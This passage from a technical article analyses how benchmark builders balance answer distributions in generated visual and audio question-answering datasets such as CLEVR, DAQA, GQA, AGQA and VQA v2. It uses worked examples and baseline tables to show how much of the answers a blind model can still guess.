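- more than 5 times the median count, where a median below 5 is treated as 5.

The 1.1 test limits how much more often a single answer can appear than the rest. The median test is meant to stop a few common answers from appearing far more often than the others. By default, the script resets all the counts to zero after every 250 scenes. The released generator has the same median test.

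If a yes/no family's candidates have the answers no, no, yes, no, no, yes, in that order, the script keeps the first "no" because a count of 0 is not more than 1.1 × 0. It rejects the second "no" because its count is now 1 and the limit is still 0. It keeps the "yes", which makes the counts one each, and then the next "no", because 1 is less than 1.1. It rejects the fifth candidate because "no" has a count of 2 and the limit is 1.1. It keeps the last "yes", which makes the counts two each.

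The leading answer can therefore never get far ahead. When the rarer answer has come up 13 times, the more common one can reach 15, which is 54% of the 28 questions. Over a very long run, its share can't exceed 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%. The median test has no effect here, because the script takes the higher of the two counts as the median.

A counting family works differently because it has 11 possible answers, from 0 to 10. In the trace below, the candidate questions have only the answers 0, 1 and 2. The limit shown is 1.1 times the second-highest count.

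| Candidate's answer | Zeros, ones and twos so far | Count of this answer | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Reject |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.1 | Keep |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.1 | Keep |
| 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 2.2 | Keep |
| 1 | 2, 3, 0 | 3 | 2.2 | Reject |
| 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 2.2 | Keep |
| 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2.2 | Keep |

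The script has now kept three questions with the answer 0, three with the answer 1 and one with the answer 2. If the next candidates alternate between 0 and 1, it will keep all of them. The 1.1 test compares only the most common answer with the second most common, so two answers whose counts rise together always pass, however far they get ahead of the other nine.

The floor of 5 keeps the median test from catching this. With 11 answers, the median is the sixth-highest count, which stays at zero until six different answers have turned up. The script treats it as 5, so an answer passes the test until its count is more than 25. The generator aims for ten questions per scene, spread evenly over the 90 families, so a family gets about 250 × 10 / 90 ≈ 28 questions in the 250 scenes before the counts reset. An answer would have to account for nearly all of them to reach the limit. Zeros and ones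 could each make up about half without triggering either test.

Removing the floor wouldn't help. The limit would then be 5 × 0 = 0, so the script would accept one question for each answer and then reject every further zero, one or two until a scene happened to produce a sixth different answer. The floor prevents this stall, but it also lets common answers accumulate more questions than rare ones.

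The script also adjusts the mix of candidates before it rejects any. For existence questions, it gets "no" answers by adding random descriptions meant to match nothing, as many as there are descriptions that match something. For counting questions, it adds one such description for every description that matches exactly one object, so zeros and ones are both common among the candidates.

### What the released data contain

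One counting family in the released CLEVR data has 7,911 questions. The answers are 2,658 ones, 2,555 zeros, 1,911 twos, 579 threes, 136 fours, 52 fives, 17 sixes, two sevens and a nine, so zeros, ones and twos make up 90%. Always answering "1" gets 33.6% of the questions right, compared with 9.1% for picking at random from the 11 possible answers.

The family as a whole breaks the generator's rule. The sixth most common answer, "5", has 52 questions, and five times 52 is 260, so the script should have stopped accepting questions with the answer "1" at 261. The family has about ten times as many. The counts for "1" and "0" do pass the 1.1 test, since 2,658 is 1.04 times 2,555.

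According to the code repository, many machines generated the questions in parallel, and the rule held only within each machine's batch. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation for the released generator, describes the settings that divide the scenes among machines. Each machine starts its counts at zero, and merging the batches adds their surpluses together.

Resetting the counts every 250 scenes would probably have produced much the same result on one machine. A family of 7,911 questions is about the size to expect in CLEVR's training split, which has 70,000 images and nearly 700,000 questions. With the early script's default settings, the split would have 280 separate counts, each allowing up to 26 questions with the same answer. One answer could therefore appear up to 280 × 26 = 7,280 times, or in 92% of the family. A builder who wants the rule to hold for the released benchmark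 has to keep one shared count or check the answers again after merging. The code suggests that no answer can be more than about five times as common as the median, and only counting the released answers shows otherwise.

Enforcing the median test on the whole family would have cut the zeros, ones, twos and threes to 261 each, leaving 1,252 of the original 7,911 questions. The best constant answer would then score about 21%, still more than twice chance. A generator that rejects questions as it goes could make up some of the loss by searching for other ways to fill the template, but large counts are rare in scenes of three to ten objects. Each object has a one-in-eight chance of being red, so even a scene with ten objects has five or more red things only about 0.4% of the time. Johnson and colleagues recognised this difficulty, and their sampler pushes the answers to counting questions towards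 a uniform distribution without requiring one.

### What a blind model still learns from CLEVR

CLEVR's baselines show how well the rule worked. Johnson and colleagues recorded the most common training answer for each type of question. They also trained, without the images, an LSTM, a neural network that reads the question word by word. The last column of the table gives the score of the best model they tested with the images. That score dates from 2016 and doesn't show what models can do today.

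| Question type | Chance | Most common answer | Blind LSTM | Best 2016 model with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 50 | 50 | 50 | 87 |
| Colour of an object | 12.5 | 12 | 13 | 81 |
| Material of an object | 50 | 49 | 51 | 88 |
| Shape of an object | 33.3 | 33 | 33 | 85 |
| Existence | 50 | 50.2 | 61.1 | 71.1 |
| Counting | 9.1 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 52.2 |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 51 | 63 | 60 |
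| Fewer | 50 | 52 | 73 | 82 |
| More | 50 | 50 | 71 | 74 |

Guessing does little better than chance on questions about an object's size, colour, material or shape, partly because CLEVR assigns these attributes at random and partly because its templates keep the answer out of the question. A template that asks for an object's size, for example, must leave that object's size slot empty, which rules out "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?"

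About half of existence questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", but the blind LSTM still gets 61% of them right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it uses the length of the question. A family's slots can be empty, so the same family can ask about a "red thing" or a "large red metal cube". In a scene with six random objects, there is a 55% chance that at least one is red, but only a 6% chance that one is a large red metal cube. A longer description is therefore more likely to have the answer "no". The rule evens out the answers only across the family as a whole, and a guesser that also uses length can score at least as well as one that ignores it.

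The early script may have strengthened this cue. Its random descriptions, which are meant to match nothing, fill about three of the four slots on average, while the descriptions it draws from a scene of six objects fill about 2.3 by a rough calculation.

The same cue works even better on questions that compare two numbers. In "Are there fewer large red metal cubes than rubber things?", the first description is long and the second is short. A scene of six objects has three rubber things on average and hardly ever a large red metal cube, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". The blind LSTM got 73% of the "fewer" questions right. The scores of a model given the images and the question's words, but not their order, support this explanation. It couldn't tell which words described which set of objects, and it scored between 49% and 54% on the three kinds of comparison. On questions about equal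 numbers, no model given the images did better than the blind LSTM.

One way to remove the cue is to count answers separately for each family and each number of filled slots. But a family with four slots would then have five groups, and its 28 questions per 250 scenes would leave only five or six for each. In a group of five, the 1.1 test allows three of one answer and two of the other, giving the more common answer a 60% share. Finer groups help only if the generator accumulates counts over many more scenes.

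The blind LSTM scored 41.7% on counting questions, seven points better than always giving the most common answer. Three of the four models given the images scored between 39% and 44%, so most of what they had learned about counting was available from the question alone.

### DAQA's rule

Fayek and Johnson's generator rejects a question if it would lead to a difference of more than 5% between the most and least common answers to its template, whereas CLEVR's 1.1 test compares only the two most common answers. The 5% limit can't apply from the start, because the first question generated from a template gives one answer a share of 100%, so a rule based on shares needs some allowance early on.

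Few clips fell short of their target number of questions after rejection. The target was five questions for each of 80,000 training clips, and the generator produced 399,924 of the 400,000. For the 10,000 test clips, the target was ten each, and it produced 99,668 of 100,000.

The scores below are percentages on DAQA's test set. "Query" questions ask which sound fits a description, such as the loudest one. The simple audio model combines a network for the sound with an LSTM for the question. The best model is MALiMo, which Fayek and Johnson designed for the benchmark in 2019.

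| Question type | Random valid answer | Most common answer per template | Blind LSTM | Simple audio model | Best audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 49.56 | 52.02 | 54.20 | 67.88 | 91.08 |
| Query | 4.75 | 7.52 | 13.09 | 30.07 | 90.60 |
| Counting | 15.66 | 32.54 | 34.22 | 46.42 | 86.35 |
| Comparing two sounds | 50.10 | 51.41 | 61.23 | 59.99 | 86.53 |
| Comparing two counts | 49.59 | 52.05 | 51.04 | 62.99 | 97.04 |
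| All questions | 34.15 | 39.72 | 44.53 | 53.65 | 88.86 |

Choosing at random among all 36 answers scores 2.76%, and always giving the most common answer scores 30.52%, but neither method uses the question's template.

The table also makes it possible to check whether the rule held. If the 5% is a difference in percentage points, the most common answer to a yes/no template can't have a share above 52.5%. The scores of 52.02, 51.41 and 52.05 all fit. For a template with k possible answers, the highest share that the rule allows is

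1/k + 0.05 × (1 − 1/k)

Guessing a random valid answer scores 15.66% on counting, which is the average of 1/k over the counting questions. The formula then gives a limit of about 19.9%, but always giving the most common answer scores 32.54%. The counting answers are therefore much less even than the rule should have allowed, although Fayek and Johnson describe the answers of each type as relatively uniform. The clips probably didn't supply enough large counts, as in CLEVR.

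Copying the style of CLEVR's or DAQA's templates doesn't guarantee balanced answers. Abdelnour, Rouat and Salvi (2021, *NAAQA*) generated CLEAR2, a benchmark about sequences of musical notes, from 942 templates modelled on CLEVR's. Always answering "yes" gets 55.6% of its existence questions right, more than either benchmark's rejection rule would allow for a large group of questions.

### How much bias is "minimal"?

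Fayek and Johnson concluded that DAQA has "minimal question-conditional bias", meaning that the question alone reveals little about the answer. They based this on a version of the blind LSTM with a separate model for each template, which scored 44.93%, about five points above the 39.72% from guessing the most common answers.

That comparison leaves out part of the bias, because the most common answers already score 5.6 points more than random valid ones, mostly because of counting questions. In total, the single blind LSTM beats random answers by 44.53 − 34.15, or 10.4 points. How much this matters depends on the model being judged. Putting the blind LSTM's score into the formula for chance-corrected retention gives 19% for the best audio model and 53% for the simple one, so the bias is not minimal for the simple model.

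The average also hides a large difference between question types. On questions that compare two sounds, the most common answer scores 51.41%, so the rule balanced the answers almost perfectly within each template. But the blind LSTM scores 61.23%, more than the simple audio model's 59.99%. The totals in the table imply that these questions make up roughly a third of the test and account for about 3 of the 4.8 points by which the blind LSTM beats the most common answers.

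The most likely cue is the typical loudness and duration of each kind of sound. A comparison template can ask whether the first sound was louder than the vehicle honking, or which of two sounds lasted longer. DAQA's 20 types of sound differ a good deal in loudness and duration, so a model that has seen many answered questions can learn that thunder is usually louder than a person typing. Fayek and Johnson don't test this explanation, but it fits the table, where the blind LSTM gained almost ten points on comparisons of two sounds and nothing on comparisons of two counts, which this knowledge wouldn't help it answer.

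DAQA's library of recordings would make such a cue very reliable. It has 20 recordings of each type, so any two types can be paired in only 20 × 20 = 400 ways. Abdelnour and colleagues point out that the training and test clips use the same recordings, and they worry that models could memorize the sounds. The shared recordings would also help a blind model, because the chance of one type being louder than another is practically the same in training and test.

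There are too few questions to fix this by counting the answers for each pair of sounds. A template that names two different types has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. With 54 templates and about 100,000 test questions, each template has around 1,850 questions, or about five per pair. Rejection also cannot balance a pair in which the same sound is always louder, because no clip gives the other answer. The builder would have to leave such pairs out or change the recordings.

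Rebuilding the benchmark with different recordings also changes what a blind model can learn. Abdelnour and colleagues had to rebuild DAQA because some of its source videos had disappeared from the internet, and they recovered only 358 of the 400 sounds. Their best model scored 64.3% on the new version. The original blind score of 44.53% is not a safe baseline for that result, because the typical loudness of a sound type depends on which of its recordings are left.

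#### Clues in the sound alone

After the answers to a template are evened out, the input still contains clues to them. Fayek and Johnson trained a model on the audio without the question, and it scored 31.27%, barely more than always giving the single most common answer. When they trained a separate model for each template, so that the template was known but the slot values were not, the audio-only score rose to 43.59%, almost as high as the blind LSTM's. On counting questions it was 37.62%, against 32.54% for giving the most common answers. This may be because longer clips contain more sounds, which makes a higher count likelier whatever sound the question names. A builder could reduce the effect by evening out the counts separately for short and long clips, but would lose questions in each group as before.

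#### One question per clip

Fayek and Johnson also trained their models on a smaller set, with the same 80,000 training clips but only one question per clip. The best model fell from 88.86% to 41.63%, while a version with one processing block instead of six scored 44.93%. The best model's new score was lower than the 44.53% that the blind LSTM, which gets no audio, had scored with the full set of questions.

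The comparison is not quite fair, because the blind LSTM had five times as many training questions as the audio model. The audio model scored 35.06% on counting and 51.74% on comparing two sounds, close to the 32.54% and 51.41% from always giving each template's most common answer. It had learned little beyond how often each answer occurs, and apparently not enough about typical loudness to match the blind LSTM's ten-point gain on comparisons. A model's blind baseline should therefore have the same number of training questions as the model, since the cues that survive balancing seem to take many examples to learn.

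## Thinning a finished pool of questions

A builder can generate all the questions first, count the answers, and then delete questions until the counts look right. The deletions are then based on the whole distribution, whereas a generator that rejects questions as it goes has to accept or reject each one before the final counts are available. The order of generation also stops mattering. Because the builder keeps the full pool, they can regroup the questions and thin them again if they find a leak later.

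The builder has to choose the question groups, the spread of answers to aim for, and how many questions to give up. These choices depend on each other. As with rejection during generation, balancing a yes/no group exactly leaves twice the rarer answer's count. The questions with the rarer answer are also the ones that a guesser gets wrong by always giving the group's most common answer. Over all the groups, therefore,

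share kept = 2 × (1 − m)

where m is the pool's mode score for that grouping. A pool with a mode score of 60% keeps 80% of its questions, and a pool with a mode score of 95% keeps 10%. Splitting groups never lowers the mode score, so finer groups never keep more questions. With many possible answers exact balance costs too much, so builders usually smooth the answers instead.

### Smoothing GQA's answers

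For GQA, Hudson and Manning use the small program attached to each question to give it two labels. The global label is the type of answer, such as "colour". The local label adds the subject, such as "apple-colour" or "table-material". They thin the global groups first and the local groups second. Within a group, the procedure works down the answers from the most frequent to the least:

1. Treat the most frequent answer as the *head* and all the others as the *tail*.
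2. If the head has more than b times as many questions as the tail, delete questions from the head until the ratio is b.
3. While deleting, keep the ratio between each answer's count and the next one's within a minimum and a maximum, so that the answers stay in the same order.
4. Move the next answer from the tail to the head and repeat.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions about the colour of apples, and b is 1.5. The answer to 700 of them is "red", and these form the head. The other 300 form the tail. The first step cuts the head to 1.5 × 300 = 450 questions, which lowers the share of "red" from 70% to 60%. In general, this step limits the most common answer to a share of b/(1 + b).

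In the second step, red and green together have 600 questions and the tail has 150, so the head is capped at 225. Deleting questions from the head at random would reduce red and green by about the same factor and leave green with about 56 questions, fewer than yellow's 100. The bounds on the ratios prevent this, but the result depends on how the builder applies them.

| Stage | Red | Green | Yellow | Brown | Share of red |
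|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 700 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 70% |
| After the first step | 450 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| Second step, no bounds on ratios | 169 | 56 | 100 | 50 | 45% |
| Second step, stop when green meets yellow | 300 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 55% |
| Second step, hold green at 100 and keep cutting red | 125 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 33% |

The ratio bounds determine where the thinning ends, because the cap alone can't. Even if all four colours were equally common, the third step would put 75% of the questions in the head and 25% in the tail, a ratio of 3, so a cap of 1.5 couldn't hold there without reversing the order. Hudson and Manning don't publish the two bounds or b, so anyone who copies the method has to pick all three numbers and check the result.

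GQA's thinning deliberately keeps the answers in order of frequency, so that real tendencies, such as most apples being red, remain in a weaker form. A model can therefore still score better by guessing the common answer, which is why GQA-OOD, a later evaluation built on GQA, scores the rarer answers separately.

When a builder thins the pool in two passes, deleting red apples in the second pass also changes the colour counts that the first pass smoothed, so the builder should recount the global groups at the end.

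### What a blind model still learns from GQA

The pool shrank from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million, about 7.5% of its original size. Some of that loss came from removing near-duplicates and adjusting the mix of question types, not only from balancing the answers, and Hudson and Manning don't report how many questions each step removed.

They report that the *entropy* of the answers rose by 72%. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If p is each answer's share, it is

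H = −Σ p × log₂ p

which is zero when one answer is always right and highest when all answers are equally common. A percentage rise says little without the starting value. A yes/no group in which 95% of the answers are "no" has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and raising that by 72% still leaves "no" correct about 89% of the time.

The baselines are more informative. In the table below, the global and local priors give the most common answer in each global or local group. The best model is MAC, which Hudson and Manning designed in 2018, and its scores are now out of date.

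| Questions | Global prior | Local prior | Blind LSTM | Best 2019 score with images | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.93 | 31.31 | 41.07 | 54.06 | 89.3 |
| Open-ended | 16.52 | 16.99 | 22.69 | 38.91 | 87.4 |
| Two possible answers | 42.99 | 47.53 | 61.90 | 71.23 | 91.2 |
| Choice between two options | 17.45 | 26.58 | 57.15 | 70.59 | 94.3 |
| Existence of objects | 49.96 | 54.00 | 74.33 | 81.49 | 88.1 |

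(The paper's abstract gives the blind LSTM 42.1%, slightly more than its results table.)

The local prior beats the global one by only 2.4 points, so knowing which object a question is about no longer helps much with guessing the most common answer. But the blind LSTM beats the local prior by almost ten points. Part of that lead is an artefact of questions such as "Is it red or green?", where the group's most common answer is often neither option. The local prior scores 26.58% on these questions, while a coin flip would score 50%. The LSTM's real lead on them is about seven points.

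The LSTM's lead on existence questions is genuine. It gets 74.33% of them right without seeing the image, and the best model with images was only seven points better. Hudson and Manning describe the LSTM's results on two-answer questions as not far above chance, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. The most likely explanation for the lead is that a question contains more words than its label does. A question about cups beside a tray on a table is labelled as a question about cups, but a blind model can also learn from the wording that the scene has a tray and a table, and cups are common in such scenes. MAC's accuracy also rose with the number of words in a question, and Hudson and Manning suspected that longer questions contain more cues.

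### AGQA, and a second attempt with finer groups

*AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021), a benchmark about home videos, soon provided a test of that explanation. The researchers generated 192 million questions about 9,600 videos, such as "What did they tidy after snuggling with a blanket?", and thinned them to 3.9 million. They balanced the answers first within each kind of reasoning, such as all questions about whether something happened, then within each concept, such as holding a dish.

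For questions with two possible answers, they deleted questions until both answers were equally common. For open-ended questions, they adapted GQA's procedure. Each step deletes questions until the ratio of common (head) to less common (tail) answers reaches a limit, b, or until another deletion would change the order of the answers by frequency. If the result is still too uneven, the process starts again with a smaller b, until the most common fifth of the answers account for at most 30% of the questions. With ten possible answers, this limits the most common one to a share of about 21%. The procedure ignores the rarest answers, which together make up at most 5% of a group, because otherwise the other answers would be cut to similarly low counts. It deletes a group entirely if only one answer ever occurs in it.

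Besides evening out the answers, they deleted questions until adding a phrase like "before washing a dish" changed the answer about as often as it didn't. Such phrases often leave the answer unchanged, so a model could otherwise do well by ignoring them.

Most of the 98% of the pool that the builders removed was surplus. Questions that check a statement or combine two statements with "and" or "but not" made up about 183 million of the 192 million, and the builders wanted them to be only a fifth of the benchmark. They kept 1.98 million of the 2.2 million open-ended questions. A builder planning to thin a pool should therefore look at the losses for each template, since the overall percentage mostly reflects which templates generate the most questions.

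The balancing did not stop blind models from guessing. The builders trained HCRN, a 2020 model for answering questions about videos, once with the videos and once without. It scored 47.42% with them and 47.00% without. On questions about whether something happened, where exactly half of the answers were "yes", the version trained without videos scored 72.12%.

*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) changed the groups used for balancing. It explains the leak with the question "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" The old group was "holding a dish", and its answers were balanced. But someone about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, where people hold dishes more often, so "before opening the refrigerator" made "yes" more likely. The new groups include that phrase.

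Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "holding a dish" group has 500 "yes" and 500 "no" answers. The 400 questions that mention the refrigerator have 320 "yes" and 80 "no", and the other 600 have 180 "yes" and 420 "no". A guesser who gives the more common answer in each part scores (320 + 420)/1,000 = 74%. Thinning each part to equal numbers of "yes" and "no" leaves 160 questions in the first and 360 in the second, so 520 of the 1,000 remain, or 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 52%.

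The new groups didn't fix questions about the order of two events, which have no such phrase. In these questions, the remaining clue to the answer was probably in roundabout descriptions, such as "the object they were holding". The builders used the program behind each question to group these questions by kind of description, so that answers are balanced within each kind.

The next table shows HCRN's scores on both versions.

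| Questions | AGQA, blind | AGQA, with video | AGQA 2.0, blind | AGQA 2.0, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something happened | 72.12 | 72.22 | 50.10 | 50.01 |
| All with two possible answers | 57.93 | 58.11 | 49.12 | 47.97 |
| Open-ended | 36.50 | 37.18 | 31.24 | 36.34 |
| All | 47.00 | 47.42 | 40.11 | 42.11 |

Finer groups brought the blind score on two-answer questions down to chance. They were probably not the only cause, because the new version also dropped one template about actions and many ambiguous descriptions. The scores with video fell just as far, which suggests that HCRN had never used the videos to answer these questions and had scored 72% on the old version by guessing.

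Models can still guess some answers to the open-ended questions in AGQA 2.0. Always giving the most common answer scores 13.05% on these questions, and HCRN scores 31.24% without the video. Adding the video raises HCRN's score by five points, another model's by less than two and a third's not at all. On the whole benchmark, the video adds 2 points for HCRN, up from 0.4 in the previous version. Judging AGQA 2.0 only by its balanced yes/no answers would therefore overrate it.

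The revision also left fewer questions. One template asks whether someone was doing something, for example carrying an object, before or after another action. The first version kept 206,000 of 392,000 of these questions, and the second kept 38,000 of 239,000. Groups this fine would leave too few questions in a pool of a few thousand.

### A smaller pool: ReasonVQA

GQA's method is still in use. In *ReasonVQA*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025) generate questions about photographs of landmarks and everyday objects from facts in Wikidata, an online database. Examples are "Who designed this skyscraper?" and "What is the capital of the country where this church is located?" They group the questions by the type of fact that gives the answer, such as architect or height, and delete some of the questions that have the ten most common answers in each group. They prefer to delete questions about the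 photographs that have the most, so that few photographs drop out of the benchmark.

They repeat the process, and each round makes the distribution of answers more even. After 20 rounds, they had removed 26,100 of 78,007 questions, about a third, which is a far smaller share than GQA or AGQA removed. In the open-ended format, the 13 models they tested lost only one point on average. GPT-4o fell from 62.8 to 60.8, and LLaVA-OV rose from 50.5 to 50.6.

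A small drop doesn't show that the unbalanced questions were hard to guess. The models had not trained on questions from this generator, so they could not have learned its answer counts, and changing those counts would have little effect on their scores. The benchmark also has a training split with the same answer distribution as the test. Training on it raised the score of PaliGemma-2-3B, a small model, from 40.1% to 66.8%. Tran and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models learn to reason from knowledge. They report no blind baseline, so some of the 27-point gain may come from learning which answers are common, as happened when Brown and colleagues trained a model on VSI-Bench-style questions without the video.

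Thinning answers also leaves each question's answer options unchanged. For a numerical answer of 6 or more, ReasonVQA's generator draws three wrong options at random between half and one and a half times the right answer, so each is about equally likely to be above or below it. Exactly one wrong option is smaller than the right answer about 3/8 of the time, so always picking the second-smallest of the four options scores about 37.5%, against 25% for chance, however evenly the answers themselves are spread. The generator's wrong dates have the same weakness, because it draws them from the ten years either side of the right one.

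### Dropping the predictable questions altogether

A cruder method deletes whole groups and leaves the rest as they are. Das, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Question Answering*, used it for a task in which an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and has to find an object before it can answer a question about it. They filtered filled-in questions, such as "What room is the refrigerator located in?", and not whole templates. They asked each one of every house that has the object, collected the answers, and computed the normalised entropy, which is

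H / log₂ k

for k possible answers and runs from 0 to 1. They dropped the question if the result was below 0.5. If refrigerators are in the kitchen in 95 houses out of 100 and in the dining room in the other five, the value is 0.29 and the question goes. They also dropped any question that occurred in fewer than four houses, because so few answers give an unreliable estimate.

A threshold of 0.5 still allows heavily skewed answers. With two possible answers, a group of questions passes even if one answer is right 88% of the time. With four, the most common answer can be right 81% of the time if the others are equally rare. Groups that pass are not rebalanced, so they keep all of their skew.

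*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) measured the answer bias that remained after thinning. Always giving the single most common answer scored 17.15%. Looking up the same question in the training set and giving its most common answer there scored 48.45%. The lookup worked because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, though the houses were different. It amounts to a mode score per template and slot value, with the modes taken from separate data. A simple classifier that averaged the embeddings of the question's words, using only the question, scored slightly higher, at 50.34%.

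The agents that did explore mostly scored worse than the blind model. The best of them in 2018 scored 53.58% when it started ten actions from the object, but 46.21% from 30 actions away and 44.32% from 50. Anand and colleagues also gave a model the last five views along the shortest path to the object, so that it didn't have to navigate, and it scored only about 56%. Those views may not have shown the object well, but a six-point gain over the blind model leaves little room to distinguish good agents from blind ones.

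In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) proposed also scoring navigation, by how much closer the agent gets to the object. Starting 50 actions away, their agent ended 2.36 metres closer and the blind agent 0.44 metres farther away, so the measure distinguishes the two. It doesn't make the answers harder to guess, though. Their agent answered 47.29% of those questions correctly, still less than the classifier that saw nothing, and they show another agent answering correctly while far from the object.

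Raising the threshold works better. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses yes/no questions that compare two or more things, such as whether one object is bigger than another, and requires a normalised entropy of at least 0.9. This limits the more common answer to about 68% for any one filled-in question. The paper's three blind models scored between 48% and 54%, and always answering "no" scored 53.28%. The filter removed questions whose answer never varies, such as whether the bed is bigger than the cup. Loudness comparisons in DAQA have the same problem when one sound is always louder. Relatively few size comparisons survived the filter, so the benchmark tests size judgement less than its list of templates suggests.

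The filter can also remove every question from parts of a small benchmark. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (2019) applied it to questions about scans of real homes and kept about 1,100, with none left for seven of the homes. The builders dropped all questions about what is on or next to an object, because there were few of them and their answers were strongly skewed.

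Dropping a group also removes its most useful questions. In the refrigerator example, an agent that guesses "kitchen" is wrong only in the five houses with a refrigerator in the dining room. Thinning the group would keep those five questions and five of the others, while the entropy filter deletes all 100.

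## Adding inputs and questions that call for the rarer answer

Thinning and filtering both shrink a benchmark. A builder who wants to keep every question can instead add new ones with the rarer answer. Suppose a yes/no group has n questions, and its most common answer makes up a share p of them. To balance the group exactly, the builder needs

new questions = (2p − 1) × n

If 95% of 1,000 questions from the door-slamming template have the answer "no", the builder needs to add 900 with the answer "yes" to balance them, which brings the total to 1,900. Balancing them by removing "no" questions instead would leave 100. Lowering the common answer's share from p to t takes (p/t − 1) × n new questions with rarer answers, where n is the original number of questions.

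The difficulty is that each new question needs an input for which the rarer answer is correct.

### A second image for the same question

VQA v1, a 2015 benchmark about photographs, shows that answers can be easy to guess even when the questions don't come from templates. People wrote its questions while looking at the photographs, so they mostly asked about things that were there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. "Tennis" was the answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the answer to 39% of those beginning "How many".

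Their remedy, released as VQA v2 in 2017, gives each question a second, similar image with a different answer:

1. Take a question, its image and its answer, and find the 24 most similar images, using the features that an image-recognition network computes.
2. Show all of this to a paid worker, who picks an image for which the question makes sense but the answer is different. "What is the woman doing?" only makes sense if the image shows a woman.
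3. Ask ten other workers the same question about the new image. Their most common reply becomes its answer.

This added about 479,000 image-question pairs, nearly doubling the benchmark. It also required about 4.8 million new answers and a search through 24 images for each question.

For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image. For about 9% of the rest, the most common reply was still the old answer. Hudson and Manning object that the method left 29% of the questions uncovered, which probably combines these two groups. The uncovered questions include some of the easiest to guess. Workers rarely found a banana that wasn't yellow, and the collection may have no photograph where the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

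Hudson and Manning also object that the answers to open questions stayed uneven. Workers could pick any image with a different answer, and many common answers were replaced by others. After balancing, "baseball" was slightly more common than "tennis" for questions beginning "What sport is".

The table shows how much this lowered the blind score. The model with images is MCB, which won the VQA challenge in 2016.

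| Test questions | Training questions | Blind model | MCB with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | v1 | 48.21 | 60.36 |
| VQA v2 | v1 | 41.40 | 54.22 |
| VQA v2 | v2, about as many as v1 | 41.47 | 56.08 |
| VQA v2 | v2, all | 43.01 | 59.14 |

The blind model scored about 50% on VQA v1 and over 40% on VQA v2, so it could still guess many of the answers. The new images did help, as the gap between the blind model and the model given images grew from 12 points to 16.

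On VQA v2's official test, the blind model scored 67% on yes/no questions, 32% on questions with a number as the answer and 27% on all others. The 67% is less bad than it looks, because always answering "yes" scores 61%. The uncovered questions are one reason that baseline is so high. Another is the scoring, which gives full credit to any answer that at least three of the ten workers gave, so a disputed question can accept both "yes" and "no". The 27% is a bigger problem, because always answering "yes" gets only 1% on those questions, so nearly all of the score comes from learning which answers go with which wording.

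### Collecting recordings for the rare answer

Benchmark builders who use templates can count the answers to each template's questions and search for new material only where an answer is scarce. Liu and colleagues did this for MUSIC-AVQA, the benchmark about musical performances, where 15 of the 33 templates were biased. Their new version, MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, adds 1,204 videos and about 8,100 questions.

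| Template | Most common answer | Share before | Questions added | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the performance? | indoor | 72.6% | 456 | 54.7% |
| Is there a [instrument] sound? | yes | 76.0% | 794 | 52.5% |
| Are there [instrument] and [instrument] sounds? | yes | 78.8% | 423 | 61.5% |
| Which [instrument] makes the sound first/last? | simultaneously | 74% | 713 | 41% |

The added questions all have answers other than the most common one. The two matching templates about which instruments are visible also received the same numbers of "no" questions, 794 and 423.

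The added questions did not fully balance the answers. By the formula for partial balance, the "indoor" template had about 1,400 questions before the addition. Exact balance would have taken about 630 outdoor ones, but Liu and colleagues added 456. The template about two sounds got roughly half of the "no" questions it needed. Counting was the hardest to balance. Before the addition, "1" and "2" made up 91% of the answers about how many kinds of instrument are visible. Afterwards they made up 80%, even though Liu and colleagues had searched specifically for ensembles and labelled 591 such videos by hand.

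Some of the new material took much less work to make. For the template asking whether the sound comes from the instrument on screen, the benchmark's builders created "no" questions by replacing the soundtracks of 794 videos with music from another instrument. Half of the replacements came from the same family, such as strings, so that the mismatch wasn't always obvious. They also mirrored videos. If the violin on the left starts first, mirroring changes the answer about its position from "left" to "right".

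Checking the existing labels can reduce the amount of new data that has to be collected. For "Is there a voiceover?", 79.6% of the answers were "no", but the labellers had used different definitions of a voiceover. Liu and colleagues settled on one definition and corrected 169 of 1,278 labels, which lowered the share of "no" to 68% before they added any videos.

#### How the scores changed

Liu and colleagues then trained two existing models, AVST and LAVISH, on a biased set and a balanced set of the same size, and tested each on both kinds of question.

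| Model | Training set | Biased test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVST | Biased | 73.07 | 69.40 |
| AVST | Balanced | 72.01 | 71.15 |
| LAVISH | Biased | 74.59 | 70.39 |
| LAVISH | Balanced | 74.00 | 73.35 |

Models trained on the biased set lost about four points when the test became balanced, while models trained on the balanced set lost less than one. The loss was concentrated in a few kinds of question. On audio-visual existence questions, such as the ones about voiceovers, AVST fell from 85.68% to 70.16%. These results show that the models had learned the old skew, but the table has no blind model, so it doesn't show how much a model could still score by guessing on the new version.

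#### Paraphrasing doesn't rebalance

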